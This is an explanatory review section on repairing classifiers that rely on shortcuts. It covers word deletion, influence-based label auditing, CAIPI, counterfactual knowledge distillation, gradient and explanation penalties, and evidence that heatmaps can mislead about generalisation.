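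EluciDebug's users improved their classifiers, but the classifiers started with only ten labelled messages, so almost anything a person knew about hockey was new to the model. With more training data, the model's weights already reflect many examples that the editor hasn't seen, and a correction based on a single example is more likely to do harm. The editor can undo a harmful edit only after noticing the harm, which requires testing each edit on examples that weren't used to choose it. When the edit targets a shortcut such as the watermark, some of those examples must be ones where the shortcut fails.

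## Correcting the training data

A person can edit a Naive Bayes classifier directly because each weight corresponds to a word. The weights of a deep network don't, so a developer has to correct bugs indirectly, for example by changing the training data and retraining or fine-tuning the network. Explanations help the developer decide which words to delete, which labels to check and which examples to add.

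### Deleting misleading words

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly. To estimate how well it would work elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject, where its accuracy was only 57.3%. They then removed many of the misleading words by hand and retrained it. Accuracy rose to 69.0% on the web pages but fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts, so a developer who compared the two versions only on held-out posts would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

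The crowd workers started from the uncleaned classifier. They knew something about religion but weren't machine learning experts, and they didn't know the web pages existed. In the first round, ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten scored words per post, and marked the words to delete. This produced ten retrained classifiers. In the second round, five workers examined each of the ten, which produced 50 classifiers, and the third and last round produced 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds. A worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

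Some workers saw random posts, while others saw posts chosen to cover as many important words as possible with little repetition. The second group deleted an average of 200 words, compared with 157 in the first, and their classifiers did better on the web pages. The workers also agreed well with one another. Of those 200 words, 174 were picked by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. A developer could therefore delete only the words that most workers mark, which fits Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's advice to rely on collective feedback, since any one person's may be wrong.

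Deleting a word removes it from every post, including those where it is relevant. For example, a frequent poster's first name may also be the name of an apostle. The model can also switch to another feature in place of the deleted one, as it would from asthma to inhaler use in the pneumonia table, which is a good reason to run more than one round. The method needs features that mean something on their own, so it suits words and columns but not pixels.

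### Finding wrong labels

If the labels are wrong, the developer may have nothing to delete and needs to know which examples to check. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took 4,147 e-mails from the Enron spam collection and flipped the labels of a random 10%. They trained a logistic regression on this data, then simulated a person who checks e-mails in a given order and corrects every flipped label they find.

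To choose the order without using the test set, they estimated each e-mail's influence on its own loss. In the influence formula given earlier, the training example $z$ also takes the place of the test example:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

This self-influence estimates how much the loss on $z$ would rise if the developer left $z$ out of the training set. A large value means that the other examples don't support the label of $z$ and the model fits it only because $z$ was in the training set. In the earlier example with the values 1, 1, 1 and 5, whose mean is 2, the self-influence of the 5 is $(2-5)^2/4 = 2.25$ and that of each 1 is $(2-1)^2/4 = 0.25$, so the developer would check the 5 first.

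Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking e-mails in order of self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than a random order or an order by highest loss. Loss is the obvious alternative because it needs almost no computation. But a model can lower the loss on a mislabelled e-mail by giving weight to a rare word in it, whereas self-influence takes into account how strongly the other e-mails constrain each weight. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) reports a further improvement on the same data. Its method requires a small validation set with correct labels and picks out the training e-mails most responsible for the wrong predictions on that set.

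A high score doesn't prove that a label is wrong. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends self-influence for deciding which labels to audit first, but describes high scores as typical of outliers as well as mislabelled examples. In the watermark example, the ten smiling faces without a watermark would probably score high, because the classifier can fit them only as exceptions. A developer who deleted high-scoring images without looking at them would remove much of the evidence against the shortcut.

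#### Four children in a hospital table

Koh and Liang also applied influence functions to a table in which every record was correct. It described 20,000 diabetic patients with 127 features each, and the task was to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of these had returned. They removed 20 of the children who hadn't returned, so that three of the remaining four had. A logistic regression trained on this table misclassified many of the children in the test set.

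Reading the model's weights didn't reveal the cause, since 14 features had a larger weight than the one that marks a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training record on the error. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next record. The right repair is to add records of other children, since correcting labels would not help and deleting the four records would leave the model with no children to learn from. The influence scores show where the data has too few examples, but someone still has to work out which change to make.

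#### What developers want to know

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who build or use machine learning systems, half of them in health care, about whether they would use explanations of this kind. None had heard of the method, although the developers spent much of their time on faults in their data. In tables, these faults included missing values, outdated records and measurements in the wrong unit.

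In a follow-up survey, 31 developers tried to explain the errors of an imaginary bird classifier and an imaginary credit-scoring model. They could choose how many influential training examples to see, from one to ten, and which change to those examples the influence scores should measure. They chose ten examples in 64% of cases, and nobody chose one. For credit scoring, 42% wanted to know the effect of removing examples, 42% the effect of giving them more weight, and 16% the effect of changing their labels. Influence functions usually estimate the effect of removing a single example.

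The developers explained that a group of examples gives a better overview of an error. This overview matters even more for shortcuts, which no single training example causes. Koh and Liang acknowledge that their estimate holds only for small changes and leave open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation.

Their simulated checker also never made a mistake. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that real people give noisy feedback and get interrupted or frustrated, so simulations may overstate how well a method works in practice.

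### Adding counterexamples

A shortcut works because the training data contains too few examples on which it fails. Instead of removing the feature, a developer can therefore add examples in which it no longer predicts the label. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, do this with CAIPI, a procedure named after the caipirinha because it uses LIME. It starts from a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones:

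1. Train the classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Select an informative example from the pool, usually one that the classifier is unsure about.
3. Show the user the predicted label and the LIME explanation.
4. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation contains irrelevant words or pixels, the user marks them.
5. For each marked feature, make $c$ copies of the example that keep the label but have a different value for that feature. The value can be random or come from another example of the same class.
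6. Add the example and its copies to the training set, retrain, and return to step 2 until the classifier is good enough or the budget of questions runs out.

In ordinary active learning, a program asks a person only to label selected examples, so this method can't correct a classifier that makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

A classifier with two features shows why the copies work. Let the score be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where only $x_1$ is relevant. A support vector machine requires a score of at least 1 for every positive example. Suppose two copies of a positive example have the same $x_1$ but different values of $x_2$, $a$ and $b$, and both score exactly 1. Subtracting the two equations gives $w_2(a-b) = 0$, so $w_2$ must be zero. Copies can also score more than 1, and then this equation need not hold, so in practice the copies only push $w_2$ towards zero.

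Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put a grey patch in a random corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training set but was random in the test set. A simple neural network trained on this data reached 48% test accuracy. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomly shaded patch raised accuracy to 82%. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% reached by a competing method that penalises the network's gradients on the patch.

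Nobody looked at explanations in this test, because the researchers knew where the patches were. In the interactive tests, they simulated a user who finds every irrelevant feature and never marks a relevant one. One of these tests used small coloured images that satisfied either both of two rules or neither, so the labels fitted both rules equally well. Corrections steered a support vector machine towards the intended rule when its regularisation favoured using few features, but had little effect when the regularisation let it keep using both rules.

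The study's only human participants were 17 students, who watched a classifier learn to recognise images with two white top corners but did not correct it. When the explanations came to highlight those corners, 65% believed the classifier had learned the right rule. When the explanations kept highlighting other pixels, 12% believed this, even though the predictions were the same. People can therefore recognise when a classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reason if the images have nine pixels and they know the rule.

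### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

CAIPI can randomise a patch or a word because a program can overwrite it without changing the rest of the example. Many shortcuts can't be isolated in this way. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, found one in microscope images of rat ovaries. An industrial partner had trained a network to distinguish primordial follicles, which have a single ring of granulosa cells, from growing follicles, which have more. Heatmaps gave no sign that the network used the rings, but they didn't show what it used instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on cut-out images of the follicles and generated counterfactuals for it, which turned one type into the other by changing the size of the follicle.

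Growing follicles tend to be larger than primordial ones. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the dataset in which 776 of the 1,507 images show small primordial follicles and 459 show big growing ones. A rule that used only size would classify 82% of these images correctly. Randomising a follicle's size takes more than overwriting a few pixels, but the generator that produced the counterfactuals can redraw the whole image.

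Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses these redrawn images as training data. It needs a trained classifier (the student), a counterfactual generator, and a teacher. In each round, the generator changes training images until the student assigns them to the other class. The teacher then compares the two versions of each image and decides whether the class has really changed.

Suppose the generator adds a watermark to a serious face, and the student now predicts "smiling" while the teacher still labels the face "not smiling". The method adds this false counterfactual to the training set with its original label. If the generator had changed the mouth into a smile, the result would be a true counterfactual. The 2023 version of the method added these too, with the new label. The 2025 algorithm adds only the false ones, since the student already classifies the true ones correctly. The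 developer then retrains or fine-tunes the student, and the next round generates counterfactuals for the corrected version.

False counterfactuals add images to the groups that are scarce in the training data. The earlier example had 490 serious faces without a watermark and only ten with one. If each of the 490 yielded a false counterfactual, the small group would grow to 500 images. The teacher only has to recognise a smile, and nobody has to label images by group or name the shortcut beforehand.

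#### How it differs from ordinary augmentation

In CFKD, the current student's errors determine the new examples, whereas ordinary data augmentation alters images without regard to what the classifier has learned. For comparison, Bender and colleagues also altered training images with their counterfactual generator's diffusion model, but without guidance from the student. The table gives average group accuracy in percent. The first four datasets each had 1,000 images and a shortcut that almost always matched the label.

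| Dataset | Original classifier | Unguided augmentation | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

The unguided images made no difference on three of the five datasets. CFKD improved the classifier on all five, with the smallest gain on hair colour. Delzer and Bender later found it the most consistently effective of the methods they compared, but their comparison wasn't independent because Bender had also developed CFKD.

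#### Feedback accuracy

The developer has to decide which round produced the best student. Validation accuracy can't reveal a shortcut, so Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy, the share of the validation images' counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. The rule that uses only the watermark has a validation accuracy of 98%, but its feedback accuracy would be close to 0 because its counterfactuals need to change only the watermark.

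In the 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues made the brightness of celebrity portraits depend on hair colour. As they corrected the classifier, its feedback accuracy rose with its accuracy on balanced test images, while validation accuracy fell. On images of colon tissue, feedback accuracy peaked in the same round as accuracy on balanced test images, but validation accuracy did not. However, feedback accuracy depends on the same generator and teacher as the repair. If the generator can't alter a feature that the classifier relies on, neither the repair nor feedback accuracy will reveal the problem.

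#### Who can be the teacher

Most of the experiments used an oracle, a second network trained on data without the shortcut. It can evaluate thousands of images and always gives the same answers. But a developer who had such data would train the classifier on it instead, so the oracle is useful only for research.

The 2025 paper compared the oracle with three other teachers on Squares, the images with a misleading background. One was a person who clicked to accept or reject each pair of images. Another was a program that used a mask of the relevant pixels to check whether the change fell mostly inside or outside them. The third accepted or rejected pairs at random. After one round, the oracle, the person and the mask program had all improved the student, and the oracle had improved it most. The random teacher had reduced the student's performance to chance.

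Bender and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra images. The comparison with a random teacher doesn't test this fairly, because a random teacher also adds wrong labels to the training set. When it rejects a true counterfactual, a square that has become bright keeps the label "dark". The comparison is better evidence that a careless teacher can ruin a classifier. The unguided augmentation is a fairer test of whether extra images help by themselves.

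The oracle may also make CFKD look more effective than it would be in practice. CFKD improved the students even when the training data contained no planted shortcut. Bender and colleagues infer that it had reduced the students' reliance on other, unknown shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the oracle had learned from more data than the students and passed on some of its general skill.

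#### When a group is empty

Methods that give more weight to rare groups need at least a few images from each. If every smiling face has a watermark and no serious face does, the rare groups have no images to reweight, and the training data can't show which feature is right. CFKD still works here, because the generator can draw a serious face with a watermark and the teacher knows what a smile is. In the 2025 experiments with empty groups, CFKD remained very stable on Squares and fairly stable on Smiling.

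The 2023 paper tested the same situation on hair colour, with a copyright tag, a brightness shift or a colour shift as the shortcut. Before the repair, accuracy on balanced test images was as low as chance (50%). The repair raised it towards the oracle's 91%. This took up to 12 rounds of 500 images, or up to 6,000 judgements, which would be much harder for a person to make than for an oracle.

### The cost of a good generator

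Some generators can't produce useful counterfactuals. If a generator changes both the mouth and the watermark, it turns a serious face without a watermark into a smiling face with one. That image belongs to the other large group, so the student learns nothing from it. Other generators fail to flip the prediction, or change only features that cover few pixels. Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with four generators, including Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which they developed to avoid these problems. The table gives average group accuracy in percent.

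| Dataset | Original classifier | With ACE | With DiME | With FastDiME | With SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE helped on all three datasets, and on Camelyon17 two of the others made the classifier worse. But SCE is slow because it backpropagates through a diffusion model many times for each image. It produces about 0.02 counterfactuals per second, so 1,000 take about 14 hours on one graphics processor.

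In October 2026, Bender and colleagues presented a faster generator, the Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE). It encodes an image with a pretrained vision model, shifts the encoding along a single direction from a dictionary of visual features, and decodes the result into a new image. It does not need a gradient-based search. The researchers measured the repair by the share of the remaining error in average group accuracy that it removed.

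| Dataset | Counterfactuals per second, SCE | Counterfactuals per second, DiDAE | Error removed, SCE | Error removed, DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.02 | 47.8 | 90.6% | 77.0% |
| Blond | 0.02 | 14.3 | 23.4% | 35.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 22.2% | 35.0% |

On Squares, DiDAE generates 1,000 counterfactuals in only 21 seconds, though the repair is less thorough than with SCE. On the two sets of real images, DiDAE was faster and more effective. But the researchers could run SCE only once on each set, and DiDAE's results on Camelyon17 varied by about ten points between runs.

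DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work. All the counterfactuals along one direction change the same feature, so the teacher can look at a collage of before-and-after pairs and judge the direction once. On Squares, this removed 80.1% of the error, compared with 79.2% when the teacher judged every image. On hair colour, it removed only 20.9%, compared with 32.7%, because the directions there mix several features and one judgement accepts or rejects all of a direction's images.

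The method can also repair classifiers of ordinary photographs. Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut in a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats by making a jet of water predict "fireboat". One round of CFKD improved accuracy mostly on pictures without a jet, where the shortcut had failed. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on those pictures, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with a jet. The repair of the freight-car classifier, which had relied on rail tracks, is less convincing. Average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, but one of the four groups had only 28 pictures and another only 17. One more correct answer among the 28 would raise the average by 0.9 points.

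For natural photographs, developers can now download a pretrained decoder and dictionary. In other domains, such as tissue samples, they have to train or adapt a generative model before they can repair the classifier. Even with the pretrained decoder and dictionary, the edits are sometimes too large. Many of the rail-track counterfactuals rearranged the whole scene instead of only adding or removing tracks, which makes it harder for a teacher to judge what changed the prediction.

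The teacher must also know the subject. Almost anyone can recognise a smile, but counting rings of granulosa cells takes training. In the 2023 follicle experiment, the researchers acted as the teacher and judged 100 counterfactuals in each of three rounds. Afterwards, the counterfactuals changed the granulosa cells instead of the size. For the photographs of boats and railway cars, the human teacher was the paper's first author. Neither experiment shows how accurately an outside expert such as a pathologist would judge such images, and the results with the random teacher show how much damage wrong judgements can do.

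## Penalising reliance on the wrong features

Counterfactual knowledge distillation needs a generator that can redraw the shortcut realistically. If a person can mark where the shortcut is, the developer can instead leave the training data unchanged and add a loss term that grows when the classifier uses the marked features.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues record the marks in a matrix $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The network then minimises

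$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the labels, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of that class. The last term is ordinary regularisation, which keeps every parameter small. The middle term squares the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each marked input feature, and is zero if no features are marked.

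Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach of making the gradients of relevant features large. They decided against it because even a sound classifier has small gradients far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since the person's marks may be imprecise.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda_1$ if the validation data contains the same shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their test, a value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the network to random guessing.

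### How the penalty differs from weight decay

Suppose a classifier has log-odds $x_1 + 3x_2$ and a person has marked $x_2$ as a shortcut. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the inputs is $(1, 3)$. A squared penalty on the $x_2$ component is $3^2 = 9$ and depends only on the second weight, whereas weight decay penalises both weights, giving $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$.

Suppose also that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data, either both 1 or both −1. All pairs of weights that add up to 4 then give the same predictions on that data, so the choice between them depends only on the extra terms in the loss.

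| Weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Weight decay | Penalty on $x_2$ | Log-odds when both are 1 | Log-odds when $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 9 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 and 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Weight decay favours a weight of 2 on both the core feature and the shortcut, which leaves the classifier undecided when the two contradict each other. The penalty on using the shortcut favours a weight of 4 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut, so the classifier gives the right answer.

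Ross and colleagues use log-probabilities instead of log-odds in their loss function. With two classes, this multiplies the 9 by $(1-2p)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of either class. The result is 5.76 at $p = 0.9$ and zero at $p = 0.5$, so a network can also reduce the penalty by becoming less certain.

### First tests on tables, images and text

For a tabular test, Ross and colleagues joined 100 breast tumour records to 100 iris flower records, so each row had 30 tumour measurements and four flower measurements. Both sets of measurements predicted the label. A small network classified 92% of the test rows correctly, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower columns from the test set. After they penalised the gradients for the flower columns, accuracy was almost the same with or without those columns. LIME would not have revealed the network's reliance on the flower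 columns, because the only column it identified as important was a tumour measurement.

The image test used handwritten digits with the same kind of misleading grey patch that Teso and Kersting later added to clothing pictures. Standard training reached 55% test accuracy. Training with the patches marked reached about 96%, the same as training on ordinary digits.

For text, Ross and colleagues used the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, without anyone marking words by hand. A program marked the features with the largest gradients in one network, trained another network with a penalty for relying on them, and repeated the process. This produces several classifiers that rely on different features, from which an expert can choose. On the posts, the most important words changed from one network to the next and mostly remained sensible, though test accuracy was unstable. On the tumour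 table, the later networks relied less on the flower columns and had higher test accuracy, although nobody had told the program which columns were misleading.

### Penalising groups of features

A gradient penalty adds computation to each training step. The step follows the gradient of the loss, and because the loss now contains a gradient itself, the step requires second derivatives. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) say in *Interpretations are Useful* that this more than doubles the memory needed. Their alternative, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), splits the network's output into a part due to a chosen group of features and a part due to everything else. It computes the split during the ordinary forward pass, then penalises the difference between the group's part and a target, usually zero.

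CDEP improved accuracy on film reviews when the training set contained misleading words. With "text" and "video" as the misleading words, the design that Idahl and colleagues criticised, accuracy on unbiased reviews rose from 56.6% to 75.4%. With "he" and "she", accuracy on sentences containing those words rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

The target for a feature's importance can also be above zero. On a table used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a standard network wrongly classified 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 22% of the white ones. Hiding the race column changed these figures only to 44% and 23%, because other columns, such as age, are related to race. Rieger and colleagues then trained the network to give race more importance, so that it could learn how race relates to the other columns. The figures fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss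 of overall accuracy.

#### Coloured patches on skin images

The main test used 19,372 photographs of benign skin lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign photographs showed a coloured patch, such as a plaster, but none of the malignant ones did. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand. The table gives AUC and the F1 score.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
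|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Standard, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but training without the patched images gave about half the improvement without a penalty term. The gradient penalty made the network worse. Memory limits had forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate for it, so part of the difference may come from those settings. The test set lacks the most important group, malignant lesions next to a patch, so the figures don't show how often each network would miss such a cancer.

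### Plant disease and the agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) give a clearer demonstration in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They trained networks to distinguish healthy sugar-beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using discs cut from the leaves and placed on agar, a nutrient gel. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point, reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two classes) of 99%, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Clustering the heatmaps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots.

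A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so a single rule marked the region to penalise in every image. Schramowski and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This matches Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that weights that layer's feature maps by their gradients. The corrected network relied on the leaf, and often on the spots themselves.

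Balanced accuracy fell to 95% on images with the original agar. The researchers had no images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value. When that value was the average of whole images, the standard network scored 50%, no better than chance, and the corrected one scored 82%. When it was the average of the background, they scored 81% and 87%. These results are better evidence than the heatmaps because they come from changing the shortcut and measuring the predictions.

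Whatever settings the researchers tried, the penalty did not fully stop the network trained on ordinary colour images from using the background, perhaps because the leaf tissue differs most at wavelengths that these images don't record. A penalty can discourage a shortcut, but the network still needs enough information about the core feature to use that instead.

### Six methods compared

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on the same data. Four methods each penalise a different type of explanation: input gradients (Ross and colleagues), Grad-CAM, influence functions and contextual decomposition (CDEP). HINT instead rewards attention to relevant regions, and the sixth method adds counterexamples, as CAIPI does. The table gives test accuracy on the clothing pictures with grey patches and on skin lesions.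 For the skin lesions, it also gives the wrong-reason score, which measures how strongly an explanation highlights the coloured patch. All figures are percentages.

| Correction | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, skin | Wrong reason, input gradient | Wrong reason, Grad-CAM | Wrong reason, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.4 | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
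| Grad-CAM penalty | 78.6 | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Influence-function penalty | 87.6 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 76.7 | 87.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 58.2 | 87.7 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7 | 87.5 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

On the clothing pictures, the input-gradient penalty matched the 89.1% accuracy that a network reached when the pictures had no patches. Rewarding the network for using the right region didn't help, because it could use the clothing and the patch at once. On the skin lesions, no method improved accuracy, although most made the explanations look better. The corrected network's heatmaps also highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible second shortcut that the researchers hadn't known about.

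Friedrich and colleagues then replaced the correct marks with arbitrary ones. On handwritten digits, CDEP improved accuracy by 17.8 points with arbitrary marks and 18.2 with correct ones, so most of that improvement can't have come from the feedback. The influence-function penalty was unstable, and arbitrary marks lowered accuracy by 22.1 points. The input-gradient penalty behaved as it should, improving accuracy by 19.9 points with correct marks and 3.3 with arbitrary ones. It still raised accuracy by 19.6 points when the marks covered only part of the patch, and a few dozen marked images were enough to overcome the shortcut.

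They also trained networks normally for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), until the networks relied on the patch, and then switched on the corrections. All the methods except CDEP and the influence-function penalty restored test accuracy. The gradient penalty can therefore repair a network that has already learned a shortcut, at least when the network is small and the shortcut is obvious.

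### Cheaper feedback

Marking pixels by hand takes a long time. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) asked people only whether a heatmap highlighted the right thing. For Waterbirds, people judged whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. Two people judged each image, and the method, Crayon, used their answers only when they agreed. Across three datasets, 5,893 people took part.

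Let $M$ be the original network's heatmap and $M'$ the heatmap of the network being fine-tuned, both with values between 0 and 1. After a "no", Crayon penalises $\sum M'M$, which is large if the new heatmap highlights the same pixels as the old one. After a "yes", it penalises $\sum M'(1-M)$, which is large if the new heatmap highlights pixels that the old one didn't. A pixel with a value of 0.9 in the old heatmap and 0.8 in the new one adds 0.72 to the penalty after a "no" but only 0.08 after a "yes".

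The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for Waterbirds and for a smile classifier that relied on hair colour.

| Method | Feedback | Waterbirds | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | None | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| More standard training | None | 22.5 | 37.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | Pixel maps | 54.0 | 42.2 |
| Bounding-box method | Boxes | 66.4 | 33.3 |
| Crayon | Yes or no | 72.3 | 83.3 |
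| Crayon with pruning of irrelevant neurons | Yes or no | 76.0 | 84.4 |

Crayon still reached 69.7% on Waterbirds with answers for only 500 of the 4,795 training images. Lee and colleagues attribute its advantage to the fact that the other methods compare a heatmap's continuous values with marks that are either 0 or 1. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lists this mismatch among the field's main difficulties, along with human outlines that leave out parts of the object. The comparison on smiles may be less fair, because that dataset had no outlines and Lee and colleagues generated maps covering the eyes and mouth.

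The "yes" answers were more useful than the "no" answers. On Waterbirds, Crayon reached 67.4% with only the "yes" penalty and 46.6% with only the "no" penalty. A "no" penalises reliance on one region, so the network can still switch to another wrong one, while a "yes" penalises reliance on everything outside a good region. But a "yes" is only possible if the biased network already relies on the right region in at least some images.

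#### Training on reasons in a separate step

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that combining the two losses is itself a problem, because they may pull the parameters in opposite directions and partly cancel. Their method alternates between the losses. It first updates the whole network on the labels. It then masks everything in the image except the region that a person marked as relevant, and trains only one extra layer to make the features of the full image resemble those of the masked image.

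One test used photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two blue birds that differ mainly in beak size. The marks showed the beak. With 60 training images, average accuracy was 68.4% with labels only, 74.9% with the input-gradient penalty and 86.0% with the two-step method. When the researchers added a red square to one species and a green square to the other in the training images, average accuracy on clean test images was 69.8%, 73.3% and 87.8%, respectively. The networks were very small and trained from scratch, so the advantage may not carry over to large pretrained ones.

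Tao and Shokri estimate that labelling an image costs 1.2 cents and marking a region costs another 3.6 cents. In a task with drawings of triangles, 50 images with labels and marks gave 83.9% accuracy, while 200 images with only labels gave 82.7%. Both sets cost $2.40 at those prices, so the marks save money only if images are scarce or expensive. If a shortcut is known, they recommend removing it from the data instead of penalising the model for using it. The skin-lesion results partly support this advice, but removal is possible only if enough useful data remains.

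### Does only the explanation improve?

All these penalties optimise an explanation, and developers often judge the result by looking at explanations. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether models with better heatmaps also make better predictions. They used two sets of chest X-rays. The first task was to recognise an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital. The second was to recognise pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set had been X-rayed from the same direction. Each test set reversed the pattern in its training set.

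The table shows AUC on the test set and the overlap between the heatmap's strongest pixels and the region marked as relevant (1 is a perfect match). GradMask penalises the gradient of the log-odds outside that region. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's activations for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled.

| Method | AUC, hospital | Overlap, hospital | AUC, direction | Overlap, direction |
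|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Training on shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the pneumonia data, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its heatmaps got slightly worse. GradMask had the best heatmaps, but its predictions were no better than chance. Viviano and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation. The corrections could also do harm when there was no shortcut to remove. When the hospitals were balanced, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63.

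These results are stronger evidence against judging a repair by its heatmaps than against penalties themselves, since several methods did improve predictions when the shortcut was present. In an artificial task where the shortcut was a box in a corner, better overlap did go with higher AUC. X-rays from two hospitals may differ throughout the image, including inside the marked region, and a penalty on location can't remove that difference. A penalty along a concept vector, as in RR-ClArC, doesn't need a location. Viviano and colleagues caution that their medical datasets were small, with large differences between training and test data.

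A more basic objection is that a network's explanations can change while its behaviour stays the same. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes how to fine-tune a network so that its heatmaps mislead but it remains accurate. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) concludes from theory and experiments that explanations do not prove that a network's decisions are sensible. It proposes keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data varies, but estimating those directions takes a lot of computation for large image collections.

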